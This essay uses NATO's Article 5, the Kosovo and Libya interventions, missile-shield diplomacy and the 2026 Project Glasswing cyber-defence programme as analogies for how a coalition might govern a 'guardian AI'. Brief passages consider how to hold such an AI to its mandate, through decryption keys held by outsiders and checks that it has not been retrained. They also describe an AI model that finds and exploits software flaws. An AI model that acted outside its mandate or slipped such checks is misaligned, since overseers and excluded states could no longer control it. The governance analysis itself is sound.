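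The treaty does not define an armed attack. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025), the allies decide case by case. An invasion clearly counts, and purely domestic terrorism does not. At summits, the allies' leaders have declared that serious cyber attacks, other "hybrid" attacks and attacks in space may also count. Jamie Shea, who worked on NATO's staff for 38 years, accepts in Forces News' *What happens if NATO triggers Article 5* that the term is broader now than in 1949. The allies broadened it without changing the treaty's wording, but even the broader reading requires that a member be attacked first.

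Article 6 limits the promise to members' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and members' ships, aircraft and troops in and around those areas. The promise also covered Algeria, then legally part of France, until Algerian independence in 1962. One purpose of the limit was to spare the United States from defending Europe's colonies, according to the defence analyst Alex Crowther in CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*. The allies owed Britain nothing under Article 5 when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in 1982. Williams (2018), in *Crisis Management versus Collective Defense*, recalls taking part in a NATO meeting where the allies tried to work out how much Britain had weakened their own defence by sending forces south.

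Article 6 limits where an attack must happen for Article 5 to apply, but not where the allies may respond. Article 5 requires only that their action aim to restore the security of the North Atlantic area, so they may act on another continent. A guardian AI with a mandate worded this way could enter a server anywhere once somebody had attacked a member.

The phrase "such action as it deems necessary" was a compromise between the European negotiators, who wanted American forces to defend them automatically, and the United States, which refused. As Crowther points out, an ally could therefore vote to invoke Article 5 and then offer only verbal support. He also reads the article as requiring a vote in which any of the 32 allies can veto the invocation. This matches practice, since the North Atlantic Council, where every ally has a seat, decides by consensus. But the treaty sets no procedure for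 invoking the article. According to NATO, each ally's duty arises once there has been an armed attack and the victim has asked for help, so one ally can block a joint declaration but cannot stop the others from sending troops.

The wording of Article 5 also does not exclude an attack by one ally on another, although the attacker would sit on the body that had to declare the attack. The Bush Center's *NATO has invoked Article 5 only once in its history* mentions recent friction among members over Greenland, so this problem is no longer purely theoretical.

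### September 2001

The allies have invoked Article 5 once. On the evening of 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, they agreed that the article would apply if the attack had been directed from abroad. They dropped the condition on 2 October, after a briefing on the investigation. Two days later, according to NATO (2001), they agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested. They would share more intelligence, guard American facilities on their soil, open their airspace, ports and airfields, help states that faced threats for supporting the campaign, and replace forces that the United States needed elsewhere. They also said they were ready to send ships to the eastern Mediterranean and radar aircraft to support operations.

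None of the eight measures committed an ally to fight. Seven radar aircraft, with 830 crew from 13 countries, helped patrol American skies until the following May, and a naval patrol in the Mediterranean continued until 2016. The United States ran its war in Afghanistan outside NATO's command, and the alliance did not take over a separate UN-authorised force there until 2003.

Russia, the largest excluded state, did not object to the invocation of Article 5 and shared intelligence with the Americans. The allies were using their mandate for roughly its intended purpose, responding to an attack on a member.

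### Tasks outside Article 5

Williams, a former British defence and NATO official, writes that Cold War NATO could do only one thing. Its members had assigned it 4.5 million troops, every unit had its place in a plan to defend West Germany, and the exercises ended in much the same way every year. After the Soviet threat disappeared, nobody could easily explain what NATO was for. "The Balkans saved NATO from irrelevance," he writes. Between 1990 and 1995, as Yugoslavia broke up, NATO came to specialise in military interventions beyond its borders. Its first air campaign, against Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, had the Security Council's authority.

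At a summit in Washington in April 1999, NATO's heads of government set out the new role in *The Alliance's Strategic Concept* (1999). It adds crisis management to collective defence and provides for "non-Article 5 crisis response operations", with forces able to deploy beyond the allies' territory. It also lists wider risks to the allies' interests, including terrorism, sabotage, organised crime, interrupted supplies of vital resources and uncontrolled migration. The allies presented these as matters for consultation rather than grounds for force, though an outsider could reasonably wonder how long that distinction would last.

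The allies did accept some limits. They would act case by case, by consensus and consistently with international law, and they acknowledged that the Security Council had the primary responsibility for peace. But they did not promise to obtain the Council's authorisation before using force. Such a promise would have been difficult to make because they had already been bombing Yugoslavia without that authorisation for a month. The Arms Control Association observed at the time that the strikes in Bosnia and Yugoslavia suggested the alliance was already willing to act outside its area.

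To cover Turkey and Greece, the allies signed a protocol in 1951 that amended Article 6, and each government had to ratify it. In 1999 they widened the alliance's purpose through a Strategic Concept, which no parliament had to ratify. The PDS, a left-wing party in the German parliament, complained to Germany's Constitutional Court that the government had needed parliament's consent. The court rejected the complaint in 2001, holding that the Strategic Concept developed the treaty without amending it.

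### Kosovo

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, the larger part of what remained of Yugoslavia. Most of its people were ethnic Albanians, and by 1998 the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, was fighting their armed independence movement and treating civilians with great brutality. The Security Council declared the conflict a threat to peace in the region and made demands under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but it did not authorise force. In early 1999 the Kosovo Albanians signed a peace agreement drafted at Rambouillet in France, and Milošević refused it. Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution authorising force, so NATO's members began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March without proposing one.

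Russia called an emergency meeting of the Council that day. The United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *NATO Action Against Serbian Military Targets Prompts Divergent Views* (1999), records several objections. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, accused NATO of trying to enter the twenty-first century "in the uniform of an international gendarme" and warned that unilateral action could spread like a virus. The Yugoslav delegate argued that NATO had stopped being a defensive alliance that day. China objected to interference in other states' internal affairs.

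NATO's members justified the bombing on humanitarian grounds, not as self-defence. The American delegate said that 30,000 people had fled in five days and that almost a quarter of a million were displaced in total. The Dutch delegate said that his country would always prefer a Council resolution but could not sit back because one or two members took a rigid view. Britain called the bombing an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe.

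On 26 March the Council voted on a Russian, Belarusian and Indian draft demanding an immediate end to the bombing. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999), only Russia, China and Namibia supported it, and twelve members opposed it. Seven of the twelve, including Malaysia, Argentina and Gabon, did not belong to NATO, so fear of the alliance was far from universal among outsiders. The vote did not authorize the bombing, however, and the draft could not have passed anyway, because the United States, Britain and France each had a veto.

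During the 78 days of bombing, Serbian forces drove out far more Kosovo Albanians than before. After Milošević gave in, the Council voted on 10 June, by fourteen to none with China abstaining, to authorise an international civil and military presence in Kosovo (United Nations, *Security Council, Welcoming Yugoslavia's Acceptance of Peace Principles, Authorizes Civil, Security Presence*, 1999), but it did not endorse the war.

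Sweden's government then set up an independent commission on the war, co-chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone. The commission concluded that NATO's campaign was illegal because the Council had not approved it beforehand, but legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the war had freed most Kosovars from long oppression. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that the commission also wanted clearer legal grounds for using force to defend human rights. Seven of the commission's eleven members came from NATO countries, according to *The Independent International Commission on Kosovo*, a library's note on its work. This is a reason for some caution about the judgment that the campaign was legitimate, and it makes the finding of illegality more credible.

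Calling the intervention "illegal but legitimate" did little to reassure states outside the alliance. If the allies could break the rule when they had a good enough reason, other governments had to predict which reasons the allies would accept.

### The responsibility to protect

The responsibility to protect was the next attempt to reconcile international law with humanitarian intervention. In 2001 an international commission set up by the Canadian government argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect one's own people, and that a state which fails badly at this loses its claim to be left alone. All UN members endorsed a narrower version at a summit in 2005. Under it, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should help. If a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its people, the other states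 say they are prepared to act collectively, by force if necessary, but through the Security Council and case by case.

The 2005 version therefore did not authorise another intervention like Kosovo. The Canadian-backed commission had discussed what might happen if the Council failed to act, including action by regional organisations that sought approval afterwards, but governments left that out. They accepted a duty to protect people in other countries, but only the Council could enforce it, and its five permanent members kept their vetoes.

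### Libya

In February 2011 the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi sent troops against an uprising, and by mid-March they were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), the resolution authorised states, acting alone or through regional organisations, to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, but ruled out a foreign occupation force.

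Two of the objections that day anticipated the later dispute. Russia complained that nobody had answered its questions about who would enforce the resolution and what limits the engagement would have. Brazil thought the measures went beyond what the Arab League had requested and might do civilians more harm than good. Germany, a NATO member, promised no forces, which the alliance's rules allowed.

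American, British and French aircraft attacked two days later and stopped the advance on Benghazi. By the end of March NATO had taken command. In April the three countries' leaders wrote in a joint newspaper article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO must continue its operations as long as he was in power. The campaign ended in October, days after rebels killed him.

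NATO's defenders could point out that the resolution had no end date and did not confine protection to Benghazi, and that Gaddafi's army was the main threat to civilians wherever it could reach them. Critics replied that the Council had demanded a ceasefire and had not authorised anyone to choose the next government. The rebels rejected an African Union peace plan in April because it left Gaddafi in place, and NATO's bombing gave them little reason to reconsider.

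The British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee later took up the criticism in *Libya* (2016). According to Middle East Eye's *A purely British exercise*, the report faulted the government for letting the aim shift from protecting civilians to changing the regime. The government rejected the committee's findings about the basis for intervening. The committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, accepts in Wired-GOV's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016) that British policy began with a desire to protect civilians.

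The resolution clearly covered the strikes around Benghazi, but it probably did not cover continuing the war until Gaddafi fell, at least in the spirit in which the abstaining states had let it pass. In October 2011 two of those states, Russia and China, vetoed a resolution on Syria, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya. Even before NATO took command, North Korea's foreign ministry had concluded that Libya had left itself open to invasion by agreeing in 2003 to give up its nuclear weapons programme.

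### Enlargement and Russia

Under Article 10, the allies may unanimously agree to invite "any other European State" that can further the treaty's principles and contribute to the area's security. States have no right to join, and outsiders have no say in who does. The alliance has grown from 12 members to 32.

Russian governments have objected to NATO's eastward expansion for most of the time since the Cold War. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that if a united Germany stayed in NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction would not move an inch to the east. Russian leaders have treated this as a broken promise. NATO replies, correctly, that no treaty ever included such a promise, but that does not settle what Gorbachev had reason to believe.

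The NATO–Russia Founding Act of 1997 set up a joint council for consultation but gave neither side a veto over the other's actions. In it, the allies stated that they had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons in new member states. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in March 1999, twelve days before NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. At that year's summit, the leaders celebrated the new members and the new missions in the same paragraph of a text available on the Acronym Institute's site. Russia also connected the two, and it suspended its cooperation with NATO over the bombing.

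Müllerson (2017) makes an outsider's case against NATO in *Military Alliances Versus Collective Security*, a paper for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian think tank. Müllerson, a former president of the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, argues that alliances need an enemy to justify their existence, and that NATO damaged collective security by expanding to Russia's borders and operating outside its area. He also accuses small American allies of provoking Russia because they count on American backing. His example is Georgia's president in 2008, but Georgia was not a NATO member and nobody came to fight for it, so the example is better evidence of the danger of vague expectations than of the danger of Article 5.

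NATO has three standard replies. The first is that its purpose is defensive, and in the Strategic Concept the allies declared that they did not consider themselves any country's adversary. The second is that new members chose to join, and NATO and Russia had both recognised in the Founding Act each state's right to choose how to ensure its security. The third is that NATO consulted Russia. This is the weakest, because the consultations gave Russia no means of stopping the bombing that alarmed it most. The second is much stronger. Estonians and Poles had their own experience of Russian rule, and a Russian veto over their alliances would have reduced their security for the sake of Russia's comfort.

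In December 2021 Russia published a draft agreement that would have barred NATO from admitting new members, and the allies refused. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine. NATO had promised Ukraine eventual membership in 2008, but had given it no date and no protection in the meantime. The invasion led Finland and Sweden to join NATO. President Putin said in 2022 that their membership was not in itself a direct threat, but that Russia would respond to military infrastructure on their territory.

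### Where the fears came from

Some of what Russia lost through enlargement followed directly from the treaty as written. Once Estonia joined NATO, Russia could no longer threaten it without risking war with the United States, and Article 10 gave Russia no say in Estonia's admission. A members-only guardian that admitted new states would have the same effect on their neighbours. Redrafting its mandate could not remove the neighbours' fear of this without also withdrawing the new members' protection.

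The fear that NATO would attack a state that had attacked no member has a different origin. Article 5 did not support the 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia, and the allies did not claim that it did. In Libya, the allies stretched a UN mandate, which they were carrying out under a role they had given themselves in the 1990s. Before 1999, NATO could point to the treaty to reassure a Russian official who worried that the alliance might go on the offensive. Afterwards that reassurance no longer worked, even if the official thought the cause in Kosovo was just.

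Excluded states would have had other fears even if NATO had interpreted its mandate faithfully, because the alliance's mandate does not bind its members when they act alone. In 2003 French, German and Belgian opposition kept NATO out of the invasion of Iraq, but the United States and Britain invaded without it. An excluded state therefore has to consider what the strongest member can do, with or without the others' consent.

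### Holding a guardian to its mandate

A members-only mandate reassures outsiders only if something stops the members from reinterpreting it. NATO's members controlled nearly all the checks on the alliance. Consensus in the North Atlantic Council stops a campaign only if an ally objects. Germany's constitutional court left the new tasks to the government. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice in 1999, but the Court found that it had no jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the bombing was lawful. The Security Council did give outsiders a real check, but the allies bombed Yugoslavia without its authorization.

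The drafters of a guardian's mandate could at least avoid the mismatch of 1951 and 1999 by requiring the same ratified amendment for a new task as for new territory. They could also give excluded states, or a body those states trust, one of the decryption keys needed for any operation that does not answer an attack on a member. Unlike a Security Council vote, a missing key would physically stop the system, provided that no member kept a complete copy of its own. The guardian would still need to act without that key when a member was attacked, and whoever certified the attack could enable misuse.

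If the guardian were built to refuse operations outside its mandate, that limit would bind the coalition only until someone retrained the guardian. Outsiders would need a way to check that no one had.

A limit that worked would have drawbacks for outsiders too. The Kosovo Albanians had no vote in NATO and no right to its protection, and a strictly defensive alliance would not have defended them against Milošević. A strictly members-only guardian would likewise not act against the mosquito-borne pathogen in the earlier example, even if the host government asked it to. The drafters could allow it to act in a non-member state at that state's request. That would cover a government that wants help against a private laboratory, but not people whose own government is the danger, as it was in Kosovo.

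## Missile shields: why a purely defensive system can frighten those it does not cover

A missile shield is a network of satellites, radars and interceptors that tracks an attacking missile and destroys it in flight. It is the existing machine most like a members-only guardian AI, because some states own it, its only job is protection, and it has to act within minutes. The Soviet leadership treated the American plan of 1983 as preparation for nuclear war, and China and Russia have raised similar objections to the American plan of 2025, even though a shield seems to threaten only an attacker. Their objections concern what a shield does for a country that also has nuclear missiles.

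### The arithmetic of striking first

Suppose the United States and a rival have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and the United States builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads. If the rival strikes first with everything, 100 warheads land, which is enough to wreck any country. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads on the ground, the rival can fire back with only 100, and 10 land. Those 10 would still kill millions of people, but a president in a desperate crisis might think the country could survive them. The shield therefore helps the United States most if it attacks first, so the rival has reason to fear the shield even if no American intends to attack.

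The shield stops 900 warheads for the victim of a first strike and only 90 for an attacker facing retaliation. The conclusion that it favours the attacker therefore depends on the assumption that cutting the number of warheads that land from 1,000 to 100 hardly changes a country's fate, while cutting it from 100 to 10 may change it a good deal. A more realistic shield strengthens the conclusion, because interceptors run out. If the shield can engage only 200 warheads and stops 90 per cent of those, 820 warheads land in a full first strike by the rival, but still only 10 land in a retaliation of 100.

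The rival can respond by building more warheads. To be sure of landing 100 in retaliation, it needs 1,000 to survive a first strike, and if only a tenth survive, it has to start with 10,000. It can also hide its missiles better, add decoys that use up interceptors, or plan to launch as soon as its radars show an attack. Launching on warning is cheap, but radars give false alarms. The security dilemma is severe here because each of these steps makes the Americans less safe than they were before they built the shield.

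Both governments had accepted much of this reasoning by 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each side two defended sites, and from 1974 only one, with at most 100 interceptors. It also banned developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space. Each side left most of its people exposed to the other's retaliation, so that neither could gain by striking first.

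### Reagan's offer

President Ronald Reagan disliked this arrangement and proposed an alternative in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. He asked Americans to imagine intercepting Soviet missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. In the text reproduced by the Center for History and New Media, he also conceded the main objection, that defences "paired with offensive systems" could look like part of an aggressive policy. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. According to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the idea "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union" and argued that nobody could separate offensive from defensive weapons.

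Reagan responded by offering to share the shield. He first made the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their first meeting, in Geneva in 1985, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find it credible. Reagan tried again at Reykjavik in October 1986. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of 11 October shows that he understood the Soviet fear that the United States might launch a first strike and use its defences to prevent retaliation. He replied that the United States had neither the ability nor the aim to do so, and proposed a treaty that would eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles and commit the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence.

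Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously. He said the Americans would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that handing over high-technology products would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get its benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

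Reagan was probably sincere about sharing the shield, but he could not guarantee it. He had little more than two years left in office, and the draft he proposed the next day barred both sides from deploying a shield for ten years. A later president and Congress would have had to hand the country's most advanced military technology to its main opponent. A treaty could have bound them in law, but the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

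On the second morning, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan argued that a technology open to everyone would threaten no one. By the last session, he and Gorbachev were discussing eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* shows that the talks broke down over the word "laboratory". Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories, and Reagan refused because he had promised Americans the programme. Gorbachev replied that he could not let the United States test a shield in space while both countries were destroying their missiles, and that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed.

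The earlier example supports him. If the rival cuts its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500, a first strike that destroys nine-tenths leaves it 50, and 5 get through the shield. The same shield therefore becomes more dangerous to the rival as the rival's arsenal shrinks. Reagan replied that once nobody had nuclear weapons, a shield would be like a gas mask, kept in case some madman rebuilt them. That works only if both sides destroy all their weapons. If each secretly kept ten warheads, the country with the shield could land ten on the other and expect one in return.

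It is less clear how much the shield itself frightened Gorbachev. On the first day he told Reagan that SDI was of no military concern to the Soviet Union, which would find a different and cheaper response. He said his problem was convincing his people and allies to cut missiles while the ABM Treaty was falling apart. He may have been bluffing, or he may have believed that Soviet engineers could beat the shield but that doing so would hurt the Soviet economy.

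### What sharing would have had to include

At Reykjavik Reagan spoke sometimes of sharing the benefits of the shield and sometimes of sharing research. These are very different offers.

If the United States had kept control of the shield and promised to shoot down missiles aimed at Moscow, the Soviet Union would have been protected against a third country or a madman, but not against the United States, which could have withheld the protection on the day it attacked.

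If the United States had handed over the designs, the Soviet Union could have built a shield of its own. In the earlier example, 1,000 American warheads destroyed 900 Soviet warheads on the ground. If a Soviet shield stopped 90 per cent of the American warheads, only 100 would arrive, and at the same rate they would destroy 90. The Soviet Union would have 910 left, and 91 of them would get past the American shield instead of 10. With two equal shields, a first strike would be almost as suicidal as it was when neither side had one.

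But the Soviet engineers would have needed to trust their copy. The American designers would know its weaknesses, and if American missiles could fool it completely, the 91 would fall back to 10. To rule that out, the Soviet side would have needed the full source designs and test data, its own factories for every part, and time to test the result. It would also have needed its shield by the day the American one began working. Complete designs would have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the American original, which would have reassured Moscow but gave the Pentagon a strong reason never to agree.

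The United States and the Soviet Union could have run one shield together, with officers from both in every control room. If either crew could cancel an interception, the Soviet Union could have switched off America's defence just before attacking. If neither could, the shield would have stopped missiles whoever fired them, as it should. But a country with radars or interceptors on its territory or satellites could have seized them and used them to intercept only the other's missiles. A coalition that shares a guardian would face the same problem, because a member could seize the data centres it hosts.

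### The Global Protection System

The two governments were able to try this after the Cold War ended. On 31 January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia told a summit meeting of the UN Security Council that he was ready to develop a global defence system jointly with the United States, in place of SDI. That June he and President George H. W. Bush issued the *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (1992, Public Papers of the Presidents), in which they agreed to work with allies and "other interested states" on the concept of a defence against limited missile attacks.

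The *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992) lists three practical steps for a high-level group to consider: a centre for sharing early warning of missile launches, cooperation on defensive technology, and a legal basis that might include changes to existing treaties. Bush announced that Dennis Ross would lead the American side and that the group would meet in Moscow within 30 days (*Public Papers of the Presidents*, 1992). Documents collected by Leonard and Routh in *Military Affairs* show that the two sides were still consulting on 22 September.

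This plan came closer to a global mandate than any other missile shield proposal, but it was vague about the issues that had divided Reagan and Gorbachev. The talks ended before the presidents had settled who would own the interceptors or who could order them to fire.

They most likely lapsed because Bush lost the election that November. Bill Clinton's administration closed down SDI in May 1993, turned to defences against shorter-range missiles, and chose to keep the ABM Treaty, which both countries would have had to amend to allow a global system. Yeltsin spent much of 1993 struggling with his parliament. The two governments also had little reason to hurry, since no country outside the established nuclear powers could yet fire a nuclear missile at either of them. By June 1999 Clinton and Yeltsin were jointly affirming the "fundamental importance" of the ABM Treaty (Disarmament Diplomacy,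 *US-Russia Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Issues*, 1999).

The idea of sharing warnings lasted longest and required the least of either side. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers of both countries would exchange data on missile launches, but the centre never opened.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty, and the case of a weak opponent

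In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The stated danger was now a "rogue state" such as North Korea or Iran with a few missiles. Critics had predicted a diplomatic uproar, but The National Interest's *A Strategic Defense Initiative* reports that Russia's reaction was muted and that Russians began to talk of building defences against rogue states too, perhaps jointly.

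Russia had thousands of warheads and the United States planned only a few dozen interceptors, so the shield could not yet stop Russian retaliation. Russian leaders worried about what it might become. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They included a gliding warhead that manoeuvres on its way to the target.

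The two sides tried once more to share missile defence. At a summit in Lisbon in November 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev proposed that Russia and NATO each shoot down missiles crossing its own sector on the way to the other. NATO's members would not leave part of their defence to a non-member and offered two separate systems that would exchange information. Russia asked for a legally binding guarantee that NATO's interceptors would not target its missiles, and NATO refused. They still had no agreement when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

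Some analysts thought a shield's design could determine which countries it frightened. According to a letter in *International Security*, *Correspondence*, Glaser and Fetter (2001) saw some value in defences against rogue states, especially systems on land, at sea or in the air that hit a missile early in its flight. A ship near North Korea could reach a missile rising from North Korea but not one rising from central Russia. The physicist Dean Wilkening makes the same distinction in *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective*, where he judges interceptors in orbit more destabilising. They can cover the whole globe, so Russia and China would have to take them into account.

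In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), the political scientist Robert Powell examines how an American missile shield would affect a nuclear crisis with a weak opponent. He treats the crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. He concludes that a shield would give the United States slightly more choices and make a rogue state readier to give way. But the shield could also make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely, because the Americans would press their interests harder.

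In an invented example, a US president will accept a 10 per cent risk of losing one city over the issue in a crisis, and the opponent has one missile. With a shield that stops half of all missiles, the president can let the risk of a launch rise to 20 per cent before the risk to the city reaches 10 per cent. If the opponent gives way early, the United States has won at less risk. If it does not, a launch is twice as likely as it would be without the shield, and the city is no safer. With a 90 per cent shield, the same president could press on even if a launch were certain.

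The earlier claim that a shield is worth most to the side that attacks first holds for two large arsenals, but Powell's case limits it. If a state fires its only five warheads at a shield with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none lands is about 59 per cent, so the shield is worth a great deal even to a country that only defends itself. The weak state still has something to fear, since its few missiles may have been what kept the United States from intervening. American officials were open about this. Powell quotes Walter Slocombe, a defence official under Clinton, who worried that without defences an aggressor might threaten American cities to keep the United States from meeting its commitments. The aggressor's neighbours would have benefited from an American government that was harder to scare off.

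### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, soon renamed Golden Dome. His order covers missiles from every kind of opponent, including China and Russia, not just rogue states. It also calls for interceptors in orbit and ways to defeat missile attacks before launch. Taken literally, it describes the shield assumed in the arithmetic.

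That May, Xi Jinping and Putin issued a joint statement that called the programme "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of ignoring the link between offensive and defensive arms. Andropov had made the same argument in 1983. China's foreign ministry added that the United States was pursuing absolute security at other countries' expense. China has more cause for worry than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling the shield a sovereign matter for the United States and saying he hoped it would lead to new talks on strategic stability.

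Canada, an ally, had a different complaint. Trump announced in May 2025 that joining the American shield would cost Canada $61 billion, or nothing if it became the fifty-first state. Canada's ambassador to the UN, Bob Rae, likened this to a protection racket. Missiles from Russia or China would cross the Canadian Arctic on their way to the United States, so Canada would get some protection whether or not it paid, and the shield needs Canadian radar sites. Trump named a price for protection but did not mention giving Canada a say in when interceptors fire, whereas Reagan had offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union.

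By late 2026 the programme was much smaller than the order had called for. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would deter a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" (El Cronista, *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*). A decapitation strike is a surprise attack to kill a country's leaders before they can order a response. Technology not yet ready, such as directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035. According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska with a few changes, some shorter-range batteries and added protection for Washington and the nuclear command.

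Golden Dome's cost and funding are also uncertain. Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully meets the order. Guetlein said in May that the larger figure did not reflect what the Pentagon was building. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion through reconciliation, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and only about $400 million in its ordinary budget (Military Times, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026). In November Republican-led appropriators cut the request sharply in a draft bill and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same week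 that work was continuing with fiscal 2026 money (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

A shield that protects the people who would order retaliation is about the least threatening kind, since it mainly makes an American counterattack more certain. It still does little to reassure Beijing. Missiles and submarines take a decade or more to build, so Chinese planners have to prepare now for the shield of 2035, and the 2025 order is the only public description of its purpose.

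### Where a guardian AI differs

A missile shield acts on launched missiles, so a state that launches none loses only the ability to threaten. By contrast, a guardian AI that finds hidden laboratories and breaks into their computers acts inside other states, before any attack. Some people on the Soviet side feared that American space lasers could strike targets on the ground. The Soviet interpreter Pavel Palazhchenko, in a memoir quoted in the U.S. State Department record, calls this concern ill-informed and recalls a Soviet physicist at Reykjavik saying that such a strike would be extremely difficult and never worth the cost. Excluded states would be right to fear that a guardian could reach into their territory, because doing so would be part of its job. Golden Dome comes closer to a guardian in one respect, since Trump's order calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch.

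Unlike a shield, a guardian could reduce the number of warheads that survive a first strike as well as help intercept them. If 100 warheads survive and the shield stops 90, 10 get through. If the guardian's surveillance found half of those 100, on submarines or mobile launchers, in time for the attacker to destroy them, 50 would be left and the shield would let 5 through. The rival would also find it hard to work out how many of its warheads would get through. Russian planners can count interceptors and watch tests, but nobody outside the coalition could tell what a guardian had learned to do since the last inspection, and a cautious government would assume the worst.

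A coalition could share a guardian in an afternoon by copying its weights, at almost no cost, whereas Reagan's successors would have needed years to hand over a missile shield. But sharing a guardian would be harder in another way, because the country that received it would gain the power to break into laboratories and ministries along with the protection. If two countries both have shields, each is safer from a first strike, but if both have guardians, each country's guardian could attack the other country.

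SDI's main purpose was to stop Soviet missiles, so the state that objected most was also the state it was built against. A guardian that watches for private groups with engineered pathogens would have an advantage over SDI, because Moscow and Beijing also want to stop those groups. This is much closer to what Bush and Yeltsin had in mind in 1992. It would be less reassuring to a government with a secret biological weapons programme.

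## Project Glasswing and the June 2026 access ban: an AI defence shared with selected countries

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human, and said it would not offer the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their own software. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Ten days later the US government barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off for everyone.

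Glasswing is the closest real case to a coalition sharing a guardian AI, but it is not a guardian and no coalition runs it. People use Mythos as a tool and decide what to do about the flaws it finds. Anthropic owns the model, chooses who can use it, and must follow American law. The countries where those users work have no vote on any of this.

### A head start for defenders

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is good at hacking because it is good at programming. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, which is known for its security and runs many firewalls, for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

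Whoever finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic therefore let defenders use the model first and held it back from general sale until it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses. The project's founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them and the other participants up to $100 million in free use of the model.

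Anthropic gave two reasons for the programme that are in tension, since the first would suit a global mandate and the second an alliance. It wanted to secure "the world's most critical software", which people in every country use. It also called this a security priority for democratic states and wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

### Who got access, and who decided

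Anthropic chose the recipients. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it selected organisations for the June group if a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements. Selecting by the size of the harm, wherever it falls, is closer to collective security than to an alliance's promise to its own members. In practice, it favours big firms in rich countries, since they write most of the software that 100 million people depend on.

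The company refused to publish the list of organisations or countries, according to the Australian trade publication IDM. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names fourteen, citing a person familiar with the matter: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already had access. Eight of the fourteen belong to NATO, while India and Switzerland have no alliance with the United States. None is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, and India is the only one that is not rich.

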